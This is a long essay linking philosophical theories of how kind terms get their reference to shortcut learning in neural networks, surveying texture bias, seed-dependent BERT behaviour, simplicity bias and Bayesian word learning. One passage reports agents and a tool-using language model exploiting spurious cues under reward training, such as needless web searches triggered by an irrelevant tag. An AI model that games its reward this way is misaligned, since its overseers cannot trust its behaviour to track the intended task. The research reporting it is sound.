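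In Miller's version, a speaker can use contact with a sample to name a kind if the sample, by belonging to that kind, gives the speaker a reliable ability to recognise other members. Miller points out that children who know fewer than a hundred words learn to respond one way to dogs and another to cats, apparently without using descriptions.

To assess these proposals, we need a test for whether a property made a difference. Papic uses a counterfactual test, which she thinks Deutsch would accept because the authors he cites on causal relevance discuss tests of this sort. Suppose that an event c has property F and causes an event e, which has property G. Then:

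- F is causally relevant if e would not have had G, had c lacked F.
- F is causally irrelevant if e would still have had G, had c lacked F.

The test gives the expected results for the beaker. If the liquid had been cold, the glass would not have broken, and if it had been hot water, the glass would still have broken. The test also seems to give the result Deutsch needs for Adam. If the creature had not been an elephant, Adam would not have said "I dub this an 'elephant'", but he would still have said it if the elephant had been silent.

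Papic replies that too many properties pass the test of causal relevance. The shape of the beaker, the thickness of the glass and the pressure in the room were also relevant to the beaker breaking. This is not a problem in physics, because a beaker can break from several relevant causes, just as a basketball can bounce because of both its shape and its density. But if "elephant" names one kind, and causal relevance is to select it, exactly one property has to pass. Adam's eyesight passes, and so do the elephant's location and size, because he would have said nothing if the elephant had been on the other side of the world or too small to see. Yet neither its location nor its size should be part of what "elephant" names.

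Papic argues that which factor we call the cause of an event, and which we treat as background conditions, depends on the interests of whoever is explaining it. We usually blame a house fire on a candle and not on the oxygen in the room, but a chemist studying combustion might mention the oxygen. If someone's interests have to select the cause of Adam's remark, the causal relation has not selected it.

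Deutsch could exclude location, size and eyesight by considering only kinds of animal, but this restriction on Adam's word would itself need an explanation, and it would not exclude "mammal". Suppose Adam would have kept quiet in front of anything except an elephant. Then he would also have kept quiet in front of anything that is not a mammal, because nothing that is not a mammal is an elephant. Being a mammal therefore passes the same test as being an elephant, and so does being a vertebrate. The beaker example is a poor guide here because heat and acidity can vary separately, whereas nothing can be an elephant without being a mammal.

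It is also doubtful that being an elephant passes the test. Papic imagines that Adam had already decided to name the next animal he met "elephant". He would then have said the same words to a mouse. If he had gone into the forest only to hunt, he would not have named anything. Which counterfactuals are true therefore depends on what Adam intended. Papic asks why the content of his intentions should not then help to fix the reference, as it does in the hybrid theory.

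Miller's version has a similar difficulty. To decide between "kangaroo" and "marsupial", he considers what ability the speaker would have gained from a marsupial that was not a kangaroo, and from a kangaroo that was not a marsupial. Jutronić objects that the real animal was both, and that nothing in these counterfactuals determines which ability should take priority. A kangaroo that is not a marsupial is also hard to imagine. She also doubts that a namer needs the ability, since people can apparently name kinds they are bad at recognising.

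### Two ways to save the purely causal theory

Reinikainen proposes, in Schloeder's summary in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, that the structure of the sample determines which kind a word names. A super-explanatory property of a kind explains many of the kind's other properties and why they occur together. Being a cat explains why the animal the speaker sees has whiskers, hunts and looks cute, while being a mammal explains much less of what the speaker perceives. On this view, "cat" therefore names cats rather than mammals, even if the speaker has no description in mind.

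Choosing the kind that explains the most about the sample is better than counting every property that made a difference, because it gives a reason to prefer "cat" to "mammal". But it also seems to favour a narrower kind than "cat". If the sample is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains everything about it that being a cat explains, and also its blue eyes and dark ears. A speaker who met several breeds might avoid this result, but people can surely name a species after meeting one animal.

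Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, raise a more general problem for theories in which the essences of things fix what a term refers to. An animal that belongs to several nested kinds has an essence for each of them, so such a theory needs a single hierarchy of kinds and a speaker who intends one level of it. But scientists do not seem to use a single hierarchy. They give the example of a Newtonian fluid, roughly one whose viscosity stays the same however fast it flows, which belongs to classifications in both physics and chemistry.

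The other way to save the theory is to give up the claim that "elephant" names exactly one kind. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that a term can partially refer to more than one thing. Adam's word might partially refer to elephants and partially to mammals until later use settles which kind it names. This avoids Papic's objection because the theory no longer requires that only one property pass the test.

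Iikawa and Sasaki think Field's proposal has an unacceptable consequence. If words can refer partially to everything that their users could not yet distinguish, "water" in the sixteenth century partially referred to both water and XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Twin Earth. Someone who called a glass of XYZ "water" would then have said something indeterminate, whereas Putnam used the example to argue that it would have been false. The proposal may still describe some new words correctly. For the dog classifier, it would mean that calling a wolf "dog" was neither correct nor a mistake.

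### Recognition and foils

Jessica Brown developed the idea of recognition further in 1998. In her account, a natural kind term gets its reference from a capacity to recognise the kind, which members of a community can have before they know any of the relevant science. She designed the account to deal with the fact that a sample belongs to several natural kinds and is often impure. Someone who says "tiger" in front of tigers, but not in front of lions or horses, does not seem to be exercising a capacity to recognise mammals. This improves on a single act of pointing, because a capacity covers many occasions and involves rejecting things as well as accepting them.

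The main objection concerns what makes a recognitional capacity a capacity for one particular kind. Brown holds that people who know no chemistry can have a capacity to recognise gold itself, not merely things that look like gold, even if a duplicate of gold exists somewhere. But they would respond to the duplicate in the same way. If the capacity covers whatever they respond to, it covers the duplicate too. For it to cover only gold, so that responding to the duplicate is a mistake, something other than their responses has to make it a capacity for gold. Papic raises this objection against Miller, whose account also relies on recognition: recognising a horse is already a way of representing it, and a person can get it wrong.

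Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher offered a more elaborate hybrid theory in 2000. They associate a term with a range of samples, a range of foils (things the term is not meant to cover), and a list of properties. Every sample has all the listed properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to the things that share a certain inner constitution. This constitution must be part of the total cause of each listed property in each sample and absent from all the foils.

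For gold, the properties might be that it is yellow, malleable and ductile. The total cause of a nugget's yellow look includes the light in the room, which varies between nuggets, so Stanford and Kitcher require a constituent that all the total causes share. One such constituent is the metallic bonding that gold shares with copper and silver. Using copper and silver as foils rules out this bonding and leaves atomic number 79. If the samples share no suitable constitution, the term fails to refer.

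Foils help the namer in the same way that photographs labelled "not dog" help a classifier, and both exclude only the kinds that somebody thought to contrast with the samples. In *Biological Kinds and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Brigandt presents a case in which samples, foils and properties do not seem to be enough to select one kind. Biologists call structures in two different species homologous if both descend from one structure in a common ancestor, as a bat's wing and a human arm do. More recently, developmental biologists have begun to use a second concept of homology, which also covers repeated structures within one organism, such as a mammal's hairs or the vertebrae in a spine.

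Brigandt argues that the purposes for which biologists use a concept help to fix its reference directly, not only by influencing which samples and foils they choose, though he accepts that descriptions may also play a part. Nineteenth-century biologists used the older concept to compare species, so it excluded vertebrae within one spine, while developmental biologists want to explain why the same structure keeps appearing. A defender of Stanford and Kitcher could suggest that the older concept used repeated structures as foils, but Brigandt replies that nineteenth-century biologists attached no importance to labelling them that way. If he is right, two groups could agree about every sample and foil and still use different concepts.

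### From naming to training

With Adam, it is hard to be sure what the causal link included, because his eyesight, memory and intentions all contributed to what he said. In the training of a classifier, the engineers can write the link down. With n examples, the average loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(p(uᵢ; θ), ℓᵢ),

where uᵢ is an input, ℓᵢ is its label, and p(uᵢ; θ) is the probability that the program assigns to the label "cow" when its parameters are θ. An example appears in the formula, and so in the updates, only as uᵢ and ℓᵢ. The animal in the field has a weight, an ancestry and an owner, but these can affect the update only by changing the pixels or the label.

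In the collection described here, every cow stands on grass and the photographs without cows have no grass. Suppose one hypothesis gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 if the photograph contains a cow and 0.1 otherwise, and another gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 if the photograph contains grass and 0.1 otherwise. Both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every training photograph, so both have an average loss of about 0.11. The loss gives equal support to any two hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to all the training inputs.

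Training may still be more likely to produce one concept than the other. Two networks with the same loss can have different parameters, and the next update may move them differently. Engineers may also add a penalty for large parameters, which could favour one of the two concepts. These influences come from the network and the training procedure, since the examples fit both kinds equally well. Experiments are needed to find out which cue the influences favour.

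Probably the best argument for a purely causal account of the network's concept uses Deutsch's idea about causal relevance. The people who wrote the labels were looking for cows, and they would have labelled a photograph of an empty meadow "not cow". The presence of a cow was therefore relevant to the label in a way that the presence of grass was not. The argument's claim about the labellers is true.

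But no photograph in the collection shows an empty meadow. As with dogs and canids, a second team asked to mark pasture would have written the same labels and trained an identical network from the same starting parameters. The teams differ in how they would have labeled photographs they never saw, and that difference has no effect on the network.

A philosopher who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument that internally identical systems can refer to different things could still hold that the two networks have different concepts, since their labels have different causes. But on this view, the labellers' intention to mark cows or pasture selects the kind. This is the hybrid theory again, except that the thought is in the labeller's head and the concept is in the network. The intention may well settle what the engineers' tag "cow" means, but we would need a further argument to show that it also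 settles what the state inside the network is about.

### Intervening on the trained network

After training, engineers can run the same network on as many altered photographs as they like. This was not possible with Adam, who met one elephant once. Suppose the network gives "cow" a probability of 0.96 for a photograph of a cow on grass. An engineer cuts out the cow and pastes it onto sand, and the probability drops to 0.12. For the empty meadow, with the gap filled in, it is 0.91. The engineer can also intervene inside the network, for example by replacing the activity of some units with their activity for a different photograph and checking whether the output changes.

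These experiments apply the counterfactual test directly and provide information that the training data lacked. In this example, the output depends much more on grass than on cows, and of the four functions that fitted the original labels, only "grass" roughly matches the results. The engineers can now predict whether the network will find cows on a beach, and they know which photographs to add to the collection. Brightness and sharpness probably affect the output too, but predicting what the network will do does not require that only one property be relevant.

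The argument against Deutsch therefore loses some of its force once we can run the experiments. "Cow" and "grass" were both candidates after training, and the intervention gives a good reason to reject "cow" as a description of what this network responds to.

Suppose the engineer tries more photographs. A snooker table gets 0.88, a green carpet gets 0.83, and a field of dry yellow grass gets 0.20. The network may have a concept of grass, which it wrongly applies to snooker tables and fails to apply to dry fields. Or it may have a concept of a certain green texture, and then all four answers, including the one for the meadow, could be correct. More photographs would locate the boundary of its responses more precisely, but both descriptions are compatible with any boundary. The intervention has changed the breadth question from one about cows and grass to one about grass and green texture.

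The full set of inputs that produce a high output is also unlikely to match any kind that people have a word for. It might include most lawns, some carpets and a few patterns that look like noise. If the engineer defined the concept's extension as that set, the disjunction problem would return, because the network could never misapply its concept.

Philosophers have had the same argument about brains. In 1984 Penelope Maddy suggested that the state of a namer's brain could determine which kind the namer picked out. She relied on the theory that people learn to perceive things by developing cell assemblies, groups of neurons that come to respond together. Contact with gold would stimulate a different assembly from contact with yellow things or with metals. If a namer has one assembly for elephants and another for grey things, there is a fact about which was active when he spoke.

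Jutronić thinks there is much to be said for this. If a namer's brain is in one state when she attends to a cat and in another when she attends to its colour, these states could give a physical basis for the difference between naming the cat and naming the colour. Interventions on a network can establish a similar difference. A network whose output depends on grass differs from one whose output depends on cows, whatever anyone intended.

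Maddy saw that the assembly alone could not fix the extension. A horse in complete darkness does not stimulate the horse assembly, while a distant cow may. She therefore treated the assembly as a fallible detector and relied on the world's natural kinds to determine what it detects. Papic objects that calling the assembly a detector already assumes what we wanted to explain, because a detector must detect something in particular and be able to get it wrong. The neurons' pattern of responses does not distinguish correct responses from mistakes.

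The same is true of units in a network. If a unit responds to both lawns and snooker tables, an engineer who calls it a grass detector treats its response to the snooker table as an error, while a colleague who calls it a green-texture detector treats that response as correct. They could agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about whether the unit has made an error.

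## Which candidate a trained network follows

A network trained on images of cows in fields may follow the cow or the grass, depending on its inductive bias. This bias comes from the architecture (the layout of the formula), the starting parameters and the way training adjusts them. Since about 2018, researchers have studied it by making images and sentences in which two cues conflict, and work from 2026 explains some of the mechanisms.

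The results depend on how closely the cues coincide in training. Two cues coincide perfectly if they agree on every training example, and partially if some examples separate them. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but not in the conditions the designers care about. If a shortcut coincides only partially with the intended cue, a network that relies on the shortcut does so despite counterexamples in its training set.

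### The history: texture against shape

In the 2010s, many researchers assumed that image classifiers recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. These classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and combine the results through many layers. Most were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always go together, since an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur.

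Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with software that combines the shapes in one picture with the texture of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such images, from 16 everyday categories, to people for 300 milliseconds each and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for the other three. All four networks therefore used both cues to some extent.

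The researchers then tested whether the architecture or the photographs caused this preference. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape for 81 per cent of the conflicting images. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but it had little need for shape when labelling the original photographs. A modified network that could only use patches nine pixels square, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network of this kind reached only 10 per cent on the repainted ones.

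Texture bias is one of many cases of shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that shortcut learning underlies many of deep learning's problems. They pointed to related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggested that shortcuts may be common to artificial and biological learners.

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

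Repainting the photographs changed the training data, but other researchers changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it on the same examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples. They then tested the copies on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. The copies' accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

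According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the starting parameters of their final layer and in how training grouped the examples into batches. Some copies came to use sentence structure, while others mostly used which words appeared. Later work found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. If each setting of the parameters is a point on a landscape and the loss is the height there, the two groups settled in different valleys of about the same depth.

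D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in several other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many programs that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. On held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

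The same paper describes ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that again differed only in their seed. Two gave similarly reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed markedly on a fifth type. A hospital using the fifth type could therefore get a better or worse classifier by luck, and could not tell which from the usual held-out test.

Pixelated images don't isolate a pair of cues as the sentences about doctors and lawyers do, so the ImageNet result is weaker evidence that the copies had learned different concepts. It does show that the training task left much of their behaviour undetermined.

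D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The marks can reflect information that is missing from the photograph, so even the best possible classifier for those photographs would use them. In a recent example from optimisation, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*) trained a program to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't affect either algorithm. But it reduced the program's R², the share of variation it explained, from 0.85 to 0.23. A program restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged scored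 0.45 both before and after. Trying more seeds would not fix this kind of failure, because the irrelevant features helped on the original problems.

### Simple cues and available cues

Random seeds explain why copies differ, but not why so many networks favour texture. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that training favours simple cues. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples using that cue alone. One cut is enough if all positive examples have a high value of a feature and all negative ones a low value, but it takes four cuts if positive and negative examples alternate in five bands.

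In their best-known experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. After training, the researchers replaced the digit in each test image with a randomly chosen digit, and the networks did no better than chance. Replacing the photograph instead made no difference. All four architectures they tested relied entirely on the digit. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

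The researchers also tested a partial coincidence, using artificial data in which a simple cue predicted 95 per cent of the labels and each of several complex cues predicted all of them. A network that used any of the complex cues could have scored 100 per cent on new examples. The trained networks scored about 95 per cent, and scrambling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. They had fitted over 98 per cent of the training examples, probably by memorising many of the exceptions to the simple cue. When the researchers removed the simple cue from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones perfectly.

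This result is extreme, and it comes from data designed to produce it. Simplicity is also only one of the properties that can give a cue an advantage. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers built inputs from two cues and made one more available by scaling up its values. A cue that was right 85 per cent of the time could then outweigh one that was right 90 per cent. Since the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have made some use of both, so the researchers measured how much more each network relied on the less predictive cue than the ideal classifier would. This excess was larger in deeper networks and nearly absent in networks without nonlinear steps.

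For a simple nonlinear network, they derived an approximate rule. Let a₁ and a₂ be the factors that multiply the two cues, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be numbers that rise with the cues' predictivity. The network relies more on cue 1 if

(a₁μ₁)² > (a₂μ₂)².

A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 85 per cent to μ = 1.04. By this rule, the network follows the weaker cue once its factor is more than about 1.24 times the stronger cue's. The derivation assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

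In a photograph, a cue can be more available because it fills more of the image. In another experiment, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each predicted the label. A network relied too heavily on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. This may explain why networks so often use backgrounds, since grass usually fills more of a photograph than the cow does. When Hermann and colleagues took pictures of birds against land or water and removed either patches of the background or the background's colour, networks got better at classifying birds in the wrong surroundings.

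### How a simple cue suppresses a complex one

These experiments showed that networks often follow the simple cue, and two papers from 2026 analyse why. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that most engineers use. Each input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all either +1 or −1. The correct label follows a rule known as XOR, which gives +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are the same. The shortcut, x₃, equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples.

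XOR is hard to learn because x₁ and x₂ each match the label only half the time, which is no better than chance. x₃ matches it nearly always, so at the start of training almost every example pushes the network's neurons towards using x₃. The push towards XOR is much weaker because it depends on a neuron's random starting weights already combining x₁ and x₂ in the right way, which they hardly do.

The proof follows the weights through three stages. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output. In the second, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially until the network's answer on a typical input is x₃. In the third, which takes up most of the training, the weight on x₃ grows more slowly, and the part of the network that could have learned XOR almost stops growing.

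The last stage depends on how the loss weights the examples. Let m be the margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. It is positive when the answer is right. An example's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 when the output is zero. If, later in training, the network gets the ordinary examples right with a margin of 3 and the exceptions wrong with a margin of −3, this factor is 0.047 for each ordinary example and 0.953 for each exception.

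If one example in a thousand is an exception, the ordinary examples push the weight on x₃ up with a combined force of about 0.047 and the exceptions push it down with a force of about 0.001, so the weight keeps growing. The ordinary examples also contain the XOR pattern, but they have lost most of their influence because x₃ already gives the right answer for them. If a quarter of the examples are exceptions, the upward force is 0.036 and the downward force is 0.238, so the weight on x₃ shrinks and the network may then learn XOR.

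LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the share of exceptions falls towards zero fast enough as the inputs get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if x₃ were uninformative. For a fixed share of exceptions, they have only simulations and a simplified analysis. In the simulations, the network learned XOR when the exceptions were common enough, but it also kept the shortcut. Some of its neurons used XOR and others used x₃, so the network had no single rule.

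Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the advantage of shortcuts in terms of the similarities between examples. An update on one photograph of a cow on grass also changes the output for other photographs with grass in them. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is a table of how strongly an update on each example affects the output on every other. For very wide networks the table stays nearly constant during training, and it can be broken down into separate patterns called eigenfunctions. With a squared-error loss, the error in pattern i after time t is

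eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) · exp(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the step size and λᵢ, the pattern's eigenvalue, sets how fast training learns it. (This λᵢ has nothing to do with the share of exceptions in the XOR proof.)

Lim and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for linear networks and clustered data. Suppose the shortcut works in two large clusters, each with 45 per cent of the examples, and fails in two small ones, each with 5 per cent. Suppose also that the centres lie at right angles to each other, one unit from the origin, and that the variance within each cluster is 0.2. Each pattern's eigenvalue is its cluster's share of the examples plus the variance, so 0.65 for the large clusters and 0.25 for the small ones. When training has reduced the error for the large clusters to 1 per cent of its initial size, 17 per cent of the error for the small clusters remains.

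In the same model, the imbalance persists after training has finished, so it is not only a result of the small clusters taking longer to learn. A cluster's final influence on the output is its share divided by the sum of its share and the variance, which gives 0.69 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. If the variance were only 0.001, both would be close to 1. The variation among cows on grass, and among cows on beaches, is therefore part of the reason the more common background dominates. It may also explain why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed very little variation in their theory, found no bias in linear networks.

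Some researchers had blamed shortcuts on the way training tends to enlarge the margins of examples the network already gets right. Lim and colleagues show that a penalty on large outputs, which limits this tendency, need not remove the preference for the shortcut. They checked the theory on larger networks and on image collections where the shortcut and the true label coincided only partly, mostly in a 95-to-5 split. For a ResNet-18, the labels suggested by the shortcut matched the patterns with large eigenvalues better than the true labels did. However, the exact results hold only for the linear model, and they note that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

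### How reliable a shortcut has to be

Both analyses imply that exceptions matter more as they become more common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by adding artificial textures to small photographs from ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the researchers varied the probability p that a photograph carried the texture of its own class. At p = 0.10 the texture predicted the class no better than chance, and at p = 1 it predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the trained networks on photographs that carried the texture of a different class.

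One version of the experiment kept seven image representations fixed, six of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. Its accuracy on the conflicting photographs was 57 per cent at p = 0.10, 45 per cent at p = 0.75 and 11 per cent at p = 1. Most of the drop came between 0.75 and 1, when the last exceptions disappeared. Blurring or otherwise degrading the photographs did not help if the texture still predicted the label perfectly.

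The researchers also trained whole networks in two stages to test whether early experience with an unreliable texture would keep them from following the texture later. After a first stage at p = 0.10, the networks classified 30.5 per cent of the conflicting photographs by the object and 6.8 per cent by the texture. After a first stage at p = 0.75, the figures were 8.8 and 74.7 per cent. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the texture was a highly reliable cue for all the networks. After one pass through the new data, the p = 0.10 networks classified 4.7 per cent by the object and 82.7 per cent by the texture. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture every time.

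The later data quickly overwrote the effect of the early exceptions. An engineer who removes a shortcut from the original training set may therefore bring it back by fine-tuning on a smaller, unchecked dataset.

Shortcuts also form when a system learns from rewards rather than labels. In the video game CoinRun, for example, agents learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied this in a language model with seven billion parameters that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. The model made several attempts at each question, and training made the attempts with correct final answers more likely.

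The researchers added a cue to the factual questions, such as an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The cue had no bearing on whether a search was needed. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue. On one set, DeepMath, it searched the web for 23.4 per cent of the problems with the cue and 1.7 per cent of those without. The reward did little to discourage needless searches, because the model lost no reward if it ignored the result and still answered correctly.

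The coincidence in this first experiment was perfect. Yang and colleagues then made it partial by reducing the share of cued training questions that were paired with searching. The table shows how much the cue changed the search rate, in percentage points, on DeepMath and on GSM8K, an easier set of problems.

| Cued training questions that went with searching | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
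|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect is clear at 80 per cent and has largely gone at 70. This doesn't establish a general threshold, because the researchers tested only one model and one cue, with a single seed at each level. The seed alone can make a large difference, as the hundred copies of BERT showed.

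The model did not always follow a cue, even one that was 100 per cent reliable. When the researchers attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems, the model ran hardly any extra code on factual questions. It had improved a great deal on factual questions during training but little in mathematics, so it had no successful habit of running code for the cue to trigger. Code-like cues attached to factual questions added only 3.5 points at most to the search rate. The strongest cue, a line that gave a web index as the question's source, added 39.2 points on GSM8K. The model had probably learned to associate such phrases with searching long before this experiment, which would have made them easier to use as cues than a programmer's tag.

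Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having a second model judge whether each tool use was necessary and reducing the reward when it was not. Some factual questions presumably carried the cue but needed no search, so the penalty would have lowered the reward for following the cue on those questions. Rewarding only correct answers did not do this.

### The same examples and different concepts

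A network does not necessarily use a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, after training both on the sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used. In these pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They looked for such surface patterns, edited sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and checked whether the model became less confident in the label associated with that pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT did. The two models have almost the same architecture but different pretraining, so the text used in pretraining may account for much of the difference.

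Architecture can also matter. Park and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits with added textures. One was convolutional, and the other used attention, which combines information from different parts of an image. When texture had perfectly predicted the digit early in training, the convolutional network classified 3.2 per cent of the digits whose shape and texture conflicted by their shape, and the attention network classified 48 per cent that way.

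A team marking cows and a team marking pasture could train identical networks if they started from the same parameters. But McCoy and colleagues show that networks trained on the same sentences with the same labels can respond very differently to a new sentence, because they started from slightly different parameters and received the examples in a different order.

This is a serious problem for the view that causal contact with examples fixes what a network's concept is about. Every copy of BERT was trained on the same examples, so if contact with them fixed the concept, all the copies would have the same concept of one sentence following from another, including the copy that got every swapped sentence wrong. A defender of the causal theory can accept this and say that the copy has the right concept but applies it badly, as a student might. But the copy's responses fit a concept of shared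 words at least as well, and they do not show which description is right. The same was true of the unit that responded to both lawns and snooker tables.

One could instead say that the copies have different concepts. The random seed then helped determine which concept each copy acquired, although nobody chose the seed with any kind in mind. On either description, testing one copy on swapped sentences gives an engineer little assurance about another, even if the two have the same training data and the same held-out score.

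## When assumptions about simplicity or sampling settle the extension

The hundred copies of BERT learned different rules from the same sentences because the sentences fit more than one rule, and the random seed determined which one each copy learned. A learner can do better if it starts with a true assumption about where its examples came from or what the correct rule is like. Researchers have proved how far some of these assumptions can narrow down the rule, but the examples alone cannot show that the assumptions are true.

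### The size principle

Suppose a child hears an adult call a passing Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings still fit, so the version space is unchanged. Yet most people would by then guess that "fep" means Dalmatian, because four Dalmatians in a row would be odd if the word meant dog.

Tenenbaum and Xu (2000), in *Word learning as Bayesian inference*, applied a Bayesian theory of concept learning to cases like this, and Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, developed the account and tested it on adults and children. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate kind a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of getting these examples if that kind is the right one (the likelihood), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum assume that each example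 comes at random from the members of the true kind h, independently of the others. If h has |h| members, any one of them has a probability of 1/|h| of being the next example, so the likelihood of n examples is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if they all belong to h, and 0 otherwise. They call this the size principle. The table applies it to three nested kinds with equal priors.

| Members of the kind | Probability after one example | Probability after three examples |
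|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.000001 |

Each further example makes the kind with 100 members ten times less likely relative to the kind with 10, although no example contradicts either.

The size principle takes into account how probable it was that these photographs would turn up and not others. The loss function of an ordinary classifier does not include this information, because it measures only how probable each label is given its photograph. Xu and Tenenbaum make a similar point about models that learn by association, including standard neural networks. If a learner hears the word "fep" at each of four sightings of Dalmatians, the word occurs with the features of dogs exactly as often as with the features of Dalmatians.

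The size principle needs a suitable prior. Suppose a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior. After seeing three Dalmatians called feps, the learner would favor the set containing just those three animals, which has a likelihood of 1/27, against 1/1,000 for a kind with ten members, and would guess that nothing else is a fep. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore give a prior of zero to nearly all sets, including grue-like ones such as dogs first seen before next Monday together with cats not seen before then. Their learner considers only the kinds in a tree, where Dalmatians branch off from dogs and dogs from animals.

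Even within the tree, equal priors do not match how people guess. A person who sees one Dalmatian called a fep usually takes the word to mean dog. People expect new words to name everyday kinds, so suppose the middle kind in the table starts with 30 times the prior of each of the others. Its probability is then about 0.75 after one example. After three, the narrowest kind is more probable, at 0.97.

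### Experiments with invented words

To see whether people reason like this, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke another language. The students saw one or three objects labelled with a word from that language, then looked through 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles and picked out the others that the word applied to. The table gives the results in terms of dogs, but the percentages are averages over all three groups.

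| Labelled examples | Other dogs chosen | Other animals chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

Three- and four-year-olds also narrowed their choices after three similar examples. In another experiment, four-year-olds did so when they saw three different objects, each labelled once, but not when they heard the label three times for the same object. The size principle predicts this, since repeating a label for one object does not provide a new sample from the kind.

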